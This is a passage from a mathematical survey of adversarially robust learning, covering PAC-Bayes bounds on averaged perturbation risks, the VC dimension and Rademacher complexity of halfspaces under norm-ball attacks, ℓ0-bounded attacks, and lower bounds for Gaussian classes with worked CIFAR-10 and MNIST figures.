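| 6 | 53.3% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 65.8% |

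A fixed network's robust accuracy cannot fall when the perturbation set shrinks, so we should expect the rise down each column. Liu and colleagues read these figures as support for training above the test budget, but a proper test of that would require training networks at several radii and attacking them all at the same radius. The new method's advantage over standard training is in fact largest where the training and test budgets are equal.

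### Averaging over sampled perturbations

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, bound a risk that is smaller than the robust risk. Their classifier is a weighted vote. The learner chooses initial weights P before seeing the sample and final weights Q afterwards, and a PAC-Bayes bound charges for the distance between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P). They define two risks:

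- The averaged risk is the probability that the vote errs on a new input after one random perturbation.
- The averaged-max risk is the probability that it errs on at least one of n random perturbations of the same input.

The averaged-max risk equals the averaged risk at n = 1. It can only rise with n, and it never exceeds the robust risk.

For the averaged risk, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all final weights at once, the weighted average error of the individual voters exceeds its value on the sample by at most

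√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ)) / (2m) )

The risk of the vote is at most twice the voters' average error. The number of perturbations per image does not appear in the bound, because perturbations of the same image are not independent observations and the proof counts each image only once. For m = 5,000, δ = 0.05 and unchanged weights, the square-root term is 3.4 percentage points whether the learner samples one perturbation per image or a thousand.

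The bound for the averaged-max risk has a similar square-root term, also without n. The number n affects this bound through the error on the sample, which takes the worst of the n perturbations for each voter separately. Voters may fail at different perturbations, so this error can be much larger than the vote's own worst-case error. With the three spam filters, every filter fails on one misspelling, so this error equals 1, although a randomly chosen filter errs with probability at most 1/3 on any given version. Viallard and colleagues bound the difference by the total variation distance between each voter's worst perturbation and a common distribution. For the filters and a uniform distribution over the three misspellings, that distance is 2/3, which is exactly the difference between 1 and 1/3.

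They tested votes of decision trees on six pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They used about 7,000 examples to train the trees and the initial weights, and 5,000 to choose the final weights. To sample perturbations, they ran the gradient attack PGD against the initial vote and added 100 small random shifts to the result. The table shows the results for telling 1 from 7, with a Euclidean radius of 1.

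| Training | Risk | Test value | Bound | Error under PGD itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Averaged | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% |
| No defence | Averaged-max | 32.5% | 68.4% | 31.5% |
| Against the sampled attack | Averaged | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Against the sampled attack | Averaged-max | 2.5% | 13.7% | 2.8% |

Few bounds for attacked classifiers come this close to the measured values. Viallard and colleagues also note that the bounds exceed the error under PGD, and describe them as guarantees on the classical robust risk. That description goes too far, because the theorems bound risks that lie below the robust risk, and PGD does not find every failure. Their inequality guarantees only that the robust risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the worst perturbed examples and the sampled ones, and this distance can be 1.

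The gap can be that large. If a classifier errs at a single point in each ball and the perturbations are uniform over the ball, both averaged risks are zero for every n, while the robust risk is 1. Ordinary classifiers can come close to this in high dimensions. Suppose a flat decision boundary passes at a distance of r/10 from an input with 3,072 coordinates. An attacker can reach the boundary with a perturbation a tenth of the maximum size, but a uniformly random point in the Euclidean ball of radius r lies beyond it with probability about one in 70 million. Sampling near a strong attack, as in these experiments, is therefore much more informative than sampling from the whole ball.

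*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two goals in 229 image models trained on seven data sets. Models trained for robustness to random perturbations kept high accuracy on clean images and had smaller generalisation gaps, but were less robust to the worst perturbation. Adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness in most cases, but with lower clean accuracy and larger gaps.

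### Learning from an attack procedure

The learners so far have needed some description of the perturbation set, or at least a way to sample from it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, give the learner only an attack procedure. It takes a classifier and a labelled example, and either returns a z in U(x) that the classifier mislabels or confirms that none exists. Their simplest method for the realisable setting combines this procedure with an online learner, which updates its classifier after every mistake.

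1. Go through the training examples and attack the current classifier on each one.
2. After a successful attack, give z to the online learner together with the label of the original input.
3. Stop after a full pass without a successful attack.

Some classifier in the class labels all of these z correctly, and each successful attack is a mistake by the online learner. The Littlestone dimension L is the smallest mistake bound that an online learner can guarantee on every such sequence. With the best online learner, at most L attacks succeed, even if U(x) is infinite. The method needs on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε training examples and L times as many calls to the attack procedure.

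L can be much larger than the VC dimension d. With 1,024 possible thresholds, L is 10, because the learner can halve the remaining possibilities after each mistake. With all thresholds on the real line, L is infinite although d is still 1.

The dependence on L is partly unavoidable. Suppose an input a has label 0, an input b to its right has label 1, and the 1,024 possible thresholds lie between them. U(a) contains every point up to some hidden position, and U(b) contains every point beyond it. Clean data contain only a and b, so the learner cannot use them to locate that position. If the attack procedure always returns a point right next to the learner's threshold, the learner can infer from each successful attack only whether to move left or right. Montasser and colleagues prove that for a class containing T thresholds, a learner can need at least log2(T − 1)/2 calls to the procedure, or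 about 5 for T = 1,024, even if it knows the distribution of clean examples exactly. They conclude that a class is robustly learnable through such a procedure exactly when L is finite, which rules out thresholds on the real line.

A more elaborate learner in the same paper needs on the order of d·d*² training examples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of L. But the number of calls it makes is proportional to L and exponential in d and d*. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* reduces the number of calls to L times a polynomial in d and d*.

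Real attack procedures miss some failures. If the learner stops updating after training with such a procedure, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee low error only against the same attacker, and only if it does not adapt. If the learner keeps updating after every successful attack, the limit of L holds in the realisable setting for any attacker, including one that changes its methods over time.

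## Linear classifiers and norm balls

For linear classifiers, a short formula gives the worst perturbation in a norm ball exactly, so there is no need to search for failures with an attack that can miss some. The formula also makes it easy to follow how the radius r affects guarantees for RERM. The effect depends on which of two standard complexity measures is used. The VC dimension of the robust loss class is the same at every radius, but the adversarial Rademacher complexity gains a term proportional to r.

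### The exact worst case

A linear classifier, or halfspace, has one weight for each of the D input coordinates and an offset b. With labels written as +1 and −1, it predicts the sign of w·x + b. Its margin on an example is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. If the attacker adds a vector δ of norm at most r to x, only the term y w·δ changes, and the lowest margin is

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖*

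Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of norm at most 1. The attacker takes the best u, stretches it to length r and points it against the label. The result depends on the norm that limits the attack:

- In the maximum norm, the attacker moves every coordinate by r against the sign of its weight, so ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm.
- In the Euclidean norm, the attacker moves straight towards the boundary, and ‖w‖* is the Euclidean length of w.
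- In the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all changes, the attacker spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, and ‖w‖* is the size of that weight.

The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, use the formula for all ℓp norms. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, derived it independently for the maximum norm.

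A CIFAR-10 photograph has D = 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If the attacker can change each value by up to 8 grey levels, then r = 8/255. When w is scaled to Euclidean length 1, the margin equals the Euclidean distance from the boundary. If all the weights also have the same size, their absolute values add up to √3072, or 55.4, and the attacker can reduce the margin by up to 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74, the largest reduction possible for any w of length 1. If w has a single non-zero weight, the attacker can reduce the margin by only 0.03.

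The formula also simplifies training. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is a common convex substitute for counting errors. It is largest where the margin is smallest, so its worst case is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + r‖w‖*). This is still convex in w and b, so an ordinary optimiser can minimise it without searching for the worst attack at each step. Khim and Loh show that the average worst-case hinge loss is at most the ordinary average plus r‖w‖* times the share of examples whose worst-case margin is below 1. The attack therefore acts like a penalty on large weights that disappears if every training example has a worst-case margin of at least 1.

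### The VC dimension stays at D + 1

Cullina and colleagues reduce learning under attack to ordinary learning by replacing each classifier with what they call a corrupted hypothesis. A corrupted hypothesis gives x a label only if the original classifier gives that label to every point in U(x). Otherwise it gives a special output that always counts as wrong. For a halfspace and a norm ball of radius r, inputs within r of the boundary get this special output. The ordinary loss of the corrupted hypothesis equals the robust loss of the original classifier, so standard VC theory applies.

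For halfspaces in D dimensions and any bounded norm ball, the VC dimension of the robust loss class is exactly D + 1, the same as without an attacker. The upper bound follows from a short linear algebra argument.

1. Multiply w and b by a positive constant so that ‖w‖* = 1, which leaves all predictions unchanged. By the formula above, the classifier withstands the attack on an example exactly when its margin there exceeds r. (A constant classifier has no such scaling, but on a finite sample it behaves like one with a very distant boundary.)
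2. Take n labelled examples and list each classifier's n margins. The margins are linear in the D + 1 numbers that make up w and b, so all these lists lie in a subspace of at most D + 1 dimensions.
3. If n is D + 2 or more, some non-zero vector u is orthogonal to this subspace. Choose the sign of u so that its entries add up to zero or more. At least one entry is then positive.
4. Suppose a classifier withstands the attack on exactly those examples where u has a positive entry. Its margin minus r is positive there and at most zero elsewhere. Multiplying these differences by the entries of u and adding up the products gives a positive number.
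5. Since u is orthogonal to the list of margins, the same sum must equal −r times the sum of u's entries, which is at most zero. No classifier can therefore produce this pattern of losses, and the class does not shatter the examples.

In the other direction, halfspaces can label the origin and one other point on each axis in every possible way. However large the radius r is, halfspaces can do this with every margin above r if these D + 1 points are far enough apart.

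In the CIFAR-10 example, the dimension is 3,073 at every radius. Counting the grey-level versions of each image, as for a finite list of edits, would give a much weaker upper bound of about 77 million. With a dimension of 3,073, about 621,000 training images are enough for RERM in the realisable setting at any radius, by the inequality used for finite lists and again with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

### Classes and sets that change the dimension

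The VC dimension of the robust loss class falls when the attacker can move an input any distance in some directions. Cullina and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers on D-dimensional inputs, the VC dimension is D + 1 − v if the set of allowed changes is convex and symmetric and the largest subspace it contains has dimension v. The attacker can push any input across a boundary that crosses one of these directions, so a classifier that depends on them fails on every input. Only classifiers that ignore these directions can differ from one another in robust loss. An attacker who can change 3,000 of 3,072 pixel values by any amount reduces the VC dimension from 3,073 to 73, although the best achievable risk will usually be much higher.

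The dimension can also rise with an ordinary maximum-norm ball for a different class of classifiers. Suppose the inputs are points with whole-number coordinates, and each classifier labels one special point +1 and all others −1. This class has VC dimension 1 because no classifier labels two points +1. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to 1. For D = 2, suppose the inputs are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with true label −1. A classifier fails on an input if the attacker can move that input to the classifier's special point.

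| Special point | Robust loss on (−1, 1) | Robust loss on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

All four patterns occur, so the robust loss class has VC dimension at least 2. The same construction in D dimensions gives a VC dimension of at least D. Each input has 3^D versions here, so linear growth in D is consistent with the logarithmic bound for finite lists. With infinitely many versions, the VC dimension can be infinite. The constant value for halfspaces therefore depends on their linear structure and would not hold for every class attacked within a norm ball.

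### A complexity term proportional to the radius

Margin bounds use more information than the number of errors. Fix a margin ρ > 0, and let an example count as a full error if its worst-case margin is zero or less, as no error if it is at least ρ, and as a fraction in between. For classifiers without an offset whose weights satisfy some norm limit, with probability at least 1 − δ,

robust risk ≤ average worst-case margin loss on the sample + (2/ρ) · A + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

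where A is the adversarial Rademacher complexity, here computed for the worst-case margins instead of the zero-one losses:

A = (1/m) · E over the signs of sup over w of ( s_1 y_1 w·x_1 + … + s_m y_m w·x_m − r‖w‖* (s_1 + … + s_m) )

Without the last term, this is the ordinary Rademacher complexity. The last term can increase the supremum only when the signs add up to a negative number, and larger weights then make the term larger. The sum of m random signs is typically of size √m and is negative about half the time. If M is the largest dual norm in the class, the attack therefore adds at most rM/(2√m) to the complexity, as Khim and Loh found.

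How M depends on the input dimension is a matter of two norms, the one that limits the attack and the one that limits the weights. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, worked out every combination. Suppose the attack has radius r in a norm whose dual is ℓq, and the ℓs norm of w is at most W. Then M = W · F, where

F = max(D^(1/q − 1/s), 1)

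and the adversarial complexity A satisfies

max( A_0, r·W·F/(2√(2m)) ) ≤ A ≤ A_0 + r·W·F/(2√m)

with A_0 the ordinary complexity. The two limits differ by a factor of at most 1 + √2. Yin and colleagues had already proved bounds of the same form for the maximum norm, with a less precise constant.

The factor F equals 1 whenever s is at most q. The table gives its value for D = 3,072.

| Norm limiting the attack | ℓ1 limit on weights | Euclidean limit on weights | Maximum-norm limit on weights |
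|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |
| Euclidean norm | 1 | 1 | 55.4 |
| ℓ1 norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the running example, with W = 1, a Euclidean limit on the weights and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the attack adds between 0 and 0.0039 to A_0, and A itself is at least 0.0027. This increase is small next to A_0, which can be as large as 0.124 if the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, giving an image a Euclidean length of about 28. The ordinary complexity has no explicit factor of √D, but for images with a fixed range of pixel values, the length of the images also grows with √D.

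### Both bounds on one classifier

The radius loosens the bound more by shrinking the margins. Suppose the learned classifier has weights of equal size and a margin of 2 on every training image. At a radius of 8 grey levels, the worst-case margin is 0.26. To keep the average margin loss at zero, ρ can then be at most 0.26, and the complexity term is divided by ρ.

The table compares the two guarantees for m = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and A_0 = 0.124, with ρ set to the worst-case margin. Strictly, the learner must fix ρ before seeing the data; choosing it afterwards adds a small term. The VC figure comes from the realisable inequality above.

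| Radius in grey levels | Worst-case margin | Margin bound on robust risk | VC bound on robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 14% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 18% | 80% |
| 4 | 1.13 | 24% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 99.7% | 80% |

Nearly all of the increase in the margin bound comes from dividing by a smaller ρ. The extra complexity term raises A by only 3% at the largest radius, while the factor 2/ρ rises from 1 to 7.7.

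The two bounds respond differently to the radius r because only the margin bound depends on distance. The shattered points that determine the VC dimension can be as far apart as necessary. The margin bound depends on the lengths of the images and the weights, so it matters whether r is large or small compared with the margins. At small radii, the data remain widely separated, and the margin bound gives a much better guarantee than the VC bound. At 8 grey levels, little of that separation remains, and the VC bound is better.

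### Limiting the sum of the weights

An ℓ1 limit on the weights removes the dimension factor under a maximum-norm attack, and Yin and colleagues suggest it as a way to improve generalisation. The limit helps when a few coordinates are enough to separate the classes, because a good classifier can then concentrate its weights on them. It does not help with the equal-weight classifier in the example, which has an ℓ1 norm of 55.4. A class with an ℓ1 limit of W contains that classifier only if W is at least 55.4, and the attack term is then as large as before.

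Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, using an exact worst-case attack and a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights. They repeated each setting ten times with new samples. The robust generalisation gap shrank as they increased the penalty.

In another experiment, they changed the dimension while keeping the Euclidean length of every image the same. They either merged each block of four pixels into one, reducing the original 784 pixels to 196, or replaced each pixel with four of half its value, giving 3,136. The gap grew with the number of pixels, as the theory predicts, but for the enlarged images this has a simple explanation. Their pixel values are halved while r is unchanged, so training a linear classifier on them is equivalent to training it on the original images with twice the radius. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a stronger attack as much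 as that of a higher dimension.

A learner may favour one norm even without an explicit penalty. When several classifiers fit the training data equally well, the optimisation method tends to select some over others, which is called implicit bias. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that this bias, whether it comes from the optimisation algorithm or the architecture, can substantially affect the robustness of a model trained by robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM). Two training runs with the same perturbation set and equally good robust training loss can therefore generalise differently.

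### Data that are easy only without an attacker

Both bounds are upper bounds on risk, so neither shows whether the attacked problem needs more data. The lower bound on A does not show this either, because it concerns the whole class, and a good learner may avoid the classifiers that overfit most. Yin and colleagues nevertheless object that the VC result cannot explain why robust generalisation is hard in practice.

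Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, proved a lower bound for distributions on which some halfspace has zero robust risk at radius r and the two classes are far apart compared with the overall spread of the data. On all of these distributions, the maximum-margin halfspace has an expected ordinary error of order 1/m, with no dependence on D. But for every learner and every m, there is at least one of these distributions on which the expected robust risk is of order D/m or more. The result covers every ℓp norm with p > 1, including the maximum norm.

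A robust classifier must place its boundary more precisely than one that only has to classify clean inputs correctly. A slight tilt leaves the clean inputs on the correct side but can bring the boundary within the perturbation radius r of some of them. In D dimensions the boundary can tilt in many directions, and only training examples near the edge of the gap between the classes help to rule these tilts out.

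A little extra room changes the result. If some halfspace has zero robust risk even at radius r + γ, the same researchers give a learner whose expected robust risk at radius r is of order

Δ²/(γ²m)

where Δ is the diameter of the input space. The dimension no longer appears explicitly. In the running example, a margin of 2 means that the boundary is 9.2 grey levels from each training image in the maximum norm. If this held for the whole distribution, γ would be 9.2 grey levels without an attacker and 1.2 at a radius of 8, which increases the bound by a factor of about 59.

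This lower bound is compatible with the VC result and with the worst-case bounds of Hanneke and Shaeiri, because learning a halfspace can take on the order of D/ε examples even without an attacker if the data have no wide margin. Learning normally takes far fewer examples when the margin is wide, but an attack that uses up the margin can remove this advantage, raising the number by a factor of order D.

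### Attacks on a limited number of coordinates

A spammer who replaces a few words, or an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, changes few coordinates but may change them a lot. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) studies attackers who can replace up to K coordinates with any real numbers.

An attacker who can change up to K coordinates by any amount can defeat every halfspace with a non-zero weight, even for K = 1, by changing a coordinate with non-zero weight until w·x has the wrong sign. The VC theorem for halfspaces does not apply because the perturbation set is not convex. For example, with K = 1 in two dimensions, the attacker can add (10, 0) or (0, 10) to the input but not their midpoint (5, 5), which changes both coordinates.

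Delgosha and colleagues therefore use truncated linear classifiers, which compute the products w_i x_i, discard the K largest and the K smallest, and predict the sign of the sum of the rest. Suppose K = 1 and the products are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The truncated sum is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The attacker can lower it most by turning the 5 into a very large negative number. The classifier then discards that number and the 4, leaving 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the prediction stays positive. The largest sum the attacker can reach is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12. In general, the lowest reachable sum is that of the D − 2K smallest products and the highest is that of the D − 2K largest, provided that more than K weights are non-zero and ties in sign are set aside. These two sums replace the dual-norm formula.

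The linear-algebra proof no longer works because a truncated sum is not linear in w. Which products the sum keeps depends on their order, and that order depends on w. Delgosha and colleagues handle this by breaking each truncated prediction into ordinary linear tests.

1. For each pair of coordinates, test whether w_i x_i is larger than w_j x_j. The C(D, 2) answers determine the order of the products.
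2. For each choice of D − 2K coordinates, test the sign of the sum of their products. There are C(D, 2K) such tests, and the order from step 1 shows which of them gives the truncated prediction.
3. The same tests also give the signs of the lowest and highest sums that the attacker can reach, and so the robust loss.
4. On m examples this makes m · (C(D, 2K) + C(D, 2)) linear tests. Each is a halfspace through the origin applied to a modified input, so the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of possible answer patterns.

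The collection of tests has the same function as the list of k versions in the bound for finite sets, although the attacker has infinitely many options. The result is that RERM over truncated classifiers, for K below D/2 and m above D + 1, exceeds the lowest robust risk in the class by at most

c · √( D · log( em · [C(D, 2K) + C(D, 2)] / D ) / m ) + 5√( 2 log(8/δ)/m )

with probability at least 1 − δ, for a universal constant c. For D = 3,072, the natural logarithm of the bracket rises from 16 at K = 1 to 118 at K = 10. For a fixed value of the main term, with c set to 1 and an excess of 10 percentage points, this multiplies the sufficient sample size by about five.

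Most of this dependence on K comes from the classifier discarding K products at each end, rather than from the attack. On clean inputs, the same tests limit the number of labellings that truncated classifiers can produce to (em · [C(D, 2K) + C(D, 2)]/D)^D. Under attack, the limit on the number of loss patterns is the same expression plus 1.

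## Two Gaussian classes

For some distributions, we can calculate the lowest robust risk that any classifier can achieve and separately study how many examples a learner needs to get close to it. The standard case has two Gaussian classes. Labels +1 and −1 are equally likely, and an input with label y is yμ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of its D coordinates. The inputs form two round clouds centred at +μ and −μ.

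### The lowest possible robust risk

Suppose the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to r, where r is smaller than ‖μ‖, the distance from each centre to the midpoint. The lowest possible robust risk is then

Φ(−(‖μ‖ − r)/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The proof compares one classifier with one attack.

1. Take the halfspace whose boundary lies midway between the centres, at right angles to μ. An input's distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side, is normal with mean ‖μ‖ and standard deviation σ. The attack succeeds if this distance is below r, which has the probability given by the formula.
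2. Against any other classifier, linear or not, the attacker can move every input with label +1 by r in the direction of −μ, and every input with label −1 by r in the direction of +μ. The classifier then faces two Gaussian classes whose centres are only ‖μ‖ − r from the midpoint.
3. The lowest ordinary error on those two classes is Φ(−(‖μ‖ − r)/σ), by a textbook result, so the robust risk cannot be lower.

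If r is ‖μ‖ or more, the attacker can bring both centres to the midpoint, and no classifier beats a coin toss. For ‖μ‖ = 2σ the formula gives:

| Radius r | Lowest robust risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5σ | 6.7% |
| σ | 15.9% |
| 1.5σ | 30.9% |
| 2σ | 50% |

More training data cannot lower any of these figures.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved the result for every norm. The attacker's best shift is the vector z in the attack ball closest to μ. The lowest robust risk is Φ(−‖μ − z‖/σ), and the best classifier uses μ − z as its weights. With Euclidean attacks, μ − z always points in the direction of μ, so the same halfspace is best at every radius. With maximum-norm attacks, the shift reduces each coordinate of μ by up to r and sets those smaller than r to zero. The best classifier ignores these coordinates, although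 they would help on clean data.

The attacker's gain therefore depends on how the difference between the classes is spread over the coordinates. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives an example with σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 6 and a maximum-norm radius of 6/√D, which is 0.11 for D = 3,072. Without an attacker, the lowest error is about one in a billion. If all coordinates of μ are equal, the attacker can cancel them all, and the lowest robust risk is 50%. If μ has a single non-zero coordinate, the lowest robust risk is about two in a billion.

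The best boundary can also move under Euclidean attacks if the classes have different spreads. Pydi and Jog (2019) solved the one-dimensional case in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. Suppose both classes are centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The best classifier assigns inputs near zero to the narrow class, with boundaries at ±1.57 without an attacker and ±2.24 when r = 0.5. The lowest risk rises from 25.8% to 36.0%. Keeping the boundaries at ±1.57 under attack would give a risk of 39.7%.

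### Pairing inputs from opposite classes

A similar calculation works for any two equally likely classes. If we pair as much of one class as possible with the other, keeping the inputs in each pair at most 2r apart, every classifier errs on at least one input in each pair, as in the threshold example. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proved that the lowest robust risk is exactly half the share that can be paired, and Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof. This pairing is an optimal transport problem, which means moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty is 0 for moves of up to 2r and 1 for longer moves. For finite samples, the pairs form a matching like the one in Feige and colleagues' graph.

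Bhagoji and colleagues applied this in 2019 to the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and to cats and horses in CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each class. In the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the lowest risk on the MNIST images was zero until the radius reached 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image uniform grey. On the CIFAR-10 images it was zero up to a radius of about 0.2, or 51 grey levels, far above the usual radius of 8.

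Larger samples contain more close pairs, which give higher values. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) used 5,000 images per class and extended the method to cross-entropy, the loss networks usually minimise in training. For Euclidean attacks, the lowest possible loss stayed at zero up to a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. In the 2019 experiments, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did not converge beyond a radius of 1.5.

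Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, extended the calculation to more than two classes. Randomising can then lower the optimal risk, which it never does with two classes. Suppose three equally likely inputs have different labels, and the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three. A deterministic classifier can be robust on only one input, so its risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels with equal probability has a risk of 1/2.

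In this table, Dai and colleagues compare the lowest risk on the training images with the best certified networks. For all ten classes, the lowest risk was zero at every radius.

| Images | Euclidean radius | Loss of the best certified network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% |

They conclude that current networks are far from optimal. This is true on the training images, where a classifier could memorise which regions belong to which image. But there may be no classifier with low robust risk on new images, because the lowest risk achievable on a sample can be far below the lowest achievable on the distribution it comes from.

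For the Gaussian classes, the lowest risk on a sample can be far below the true value. For D = 3,072 and ‖μ‖ = 2σ, two inputs from opposite classes are typically 78σ apart, because the noise in thousands of coordinates adds up. With 2,000 inputs per class there are four million such pairs, and even the closest pair is very likely more than 70σ apart. The lowest risk on the sample would therefore be zero at r = 35σ, although the true value reaches 50% at r = 2σ. Bhagoji and colleagues observed the same effect in 2021 on simulated Gaussian data and found that it grows with the dimension. A value of zero is therefore very weak evidence that there is no real limit, although a positive value on a large sample is good evidence of one.

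### One example for ordinary accuracy, many for robust accuracy

The other part of the problem is how much data learning requires when μ is unknown. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) chose a setting in which ordinary learning is as easy as possible, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The centre μ has length √D, so its coordinates are typically of size 1, and σ is at most a small constant times D^(1/4). A single training example (x, y) is then enough, because the halfspace with weights yx has an ordinary error of at most 1% with high probability.

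For maximum-norm attacks of radius r, Schmidt and colleagues analyse the halfspace whose weights are the average of y_i x_i over m examples. With high probability its robust risk is at most 1% if

- m ≥ 1, for r up to D^(−1/4)/4
- m ≥ c · r² √D, for r between D^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4

where c is a universal constant. They also prove that, for σ equal to a constant times D^(1/4), every learner has an expected robust risk of at least (1 − 1/D)/2, nearly a coin toss, if

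m ≤ c′ · r² √D / log D

This lower bound assumes that μ is random, with standard normal coordinates. At a fixed radius, the number of examples needed for robust learning therefore grows like √D, up to a logarithmic factor, while ordinary learning needs one example. Doubling the radius multiplies both bounds by four.

The dual-norm formula for linear classifiers explains the upper bound. The averaged weights contain noise of size σ/√m in every coordinate. On clean inputs, this noise contributes positive and negative terms that largely cancel. A maximum-norm attacker can push each coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the noise terms add up and reduce the margin by about 0.8 · rDσ/√m. The signal contributes about D, so the margin stays positive only if m exceeds about 0.64 · r²σ², which is proportional to r²√D.

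The next table applies the formula with r = 1/4, every coordinate of μ equal to +1 or −1, and σ = 0.645 · D^(1/4). It replaces sums over coordinates with their averages, so the figures are typical values.

| D | Ordinary error after one example | Robust risk after one example | Examples for a robust risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.9% | about 50% | 5 |
| 150,528 | 0.8% | over 99% | 14 |
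| 10,000,000 | 0.8% | over 99% | 71 |

The lowest achievable robust risk is practically zero in every row (below 10^(−17) for D = 3,072), so the attacker barely limits how accurate a classifier can be. The extra examples are needed only to learn a robust classifier from data.

### Why no learner can avoid the cost

The proof of the lower bound uses the same shift as the calculation of the lowest risk, but applies it to what the learner knows about μ.

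1. Draw each coordinate of μ from a standard normal distribution, and let the learner know this. A learner that fails on average over μ also fails for some particular μ.
2. After m examples, the best estimate of μ is μ̂ = (y_1 x_1 + … + y_m x_m)/(m + σ²).
3. Given the sample, the next input is Gaussian with centre +μ̂ if its label is +1 and −μ̂ if its label is −1. The spread is the same in both cases.
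4. If no coordinate of μ̂ is larger than r in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ̂ from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both centres move to zero, and the altered input contains no information about its label. Every classifier then errs half the time on average.
5. The coordinates of μ̂ have variance m/(m + σ²), so the largest of them is about √(2 ln D · m/(m + σ²)). It stays below r as long as m is less than about σ²r²/(2 ln D), which is of order r²√D/log D.

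The attacker needs only the training sample to compute this shift, so one perturbation per class works against every model trained on the same data. However, the bound is asymptotic. With the values of σ and r from the table, it rules out success with a single training example only once D reaches about a million.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal calculated the exact minimum loss for this problem. The optimal learner treats μ̂ as the true centre, shrinks each coordinate towards zero by r, and sets those smaller than r in magnitude to zero. For large D and a fixed radius, their formula implies that this learner succeeds with on the order of r²√D/log D examples. This matches the form of the lower bound, so plain averaging uses more examples than necessary by a logarithmic factor.

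### Rates for larger samples

The √D result concerns the first few examples, when m is much smaller than D. Dan and colleagues studied how fast the robust risk approaches its minimum once the sample is large enough to estimate the centre and the spread in every direction. For Euclidean attacks on round classes, the excess robust risk is of order

exp(−(‖μ‖ − r)²/(2σ²)) · D/m

up to factors that vary much more slowly with (‖μ‖ − r)/σ. They prove that one learner achieves this rate and that no learner can beat it on all such problems. Their lower bound reuses the fixed shift, which makes learning at radius r at least as hard as ordinary learning with the centres moved closer together.

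With ‖μ‖ = 2σ, the exponential factor rises from 0.135 without an attacker to 0.607 at r = σ, so reaching the same excess risk takes about 4.5 times as many examples. But the lowest achievable risk rises about sevenfold over the same range. If the target excess risk is instead a fixed fraction of the lowest achievable risk, such as a tenth, the learner needs roughly as many examples as without an attacker. For a fixed excess risk, the increase can be much larger when the classes are well separated. With ‖μ‖ = 6σ and r = 3σ, the learner needs about 730,000 times as many examples.

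Their learner estimates μ and the noise covariance, calculates the attacker's best shift for these estimates, and subtracts it before computing the weights. Schmidt and colleagues' average omits this subtraction, so it converges to the best classifier for clean data. In a simulation with 50 dimensions and a maximum-norm radius of 0.1, the average's excess robust risk levelled off above zero, while the new learner's continued to fall.

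### Rounding removes the cost for binary inputs

Schmidt and colleagues also constructed a problem in which a simple nonlinear step makes the extra examples unnecessary. Each of an input's D coordinates is +1 or −1 and matches the corresponding coordinate of a hidden pattern (reversed for label −1) with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ is at least a constant times D^(−1/4), a single example again gives an ordinary error of at most 1%.

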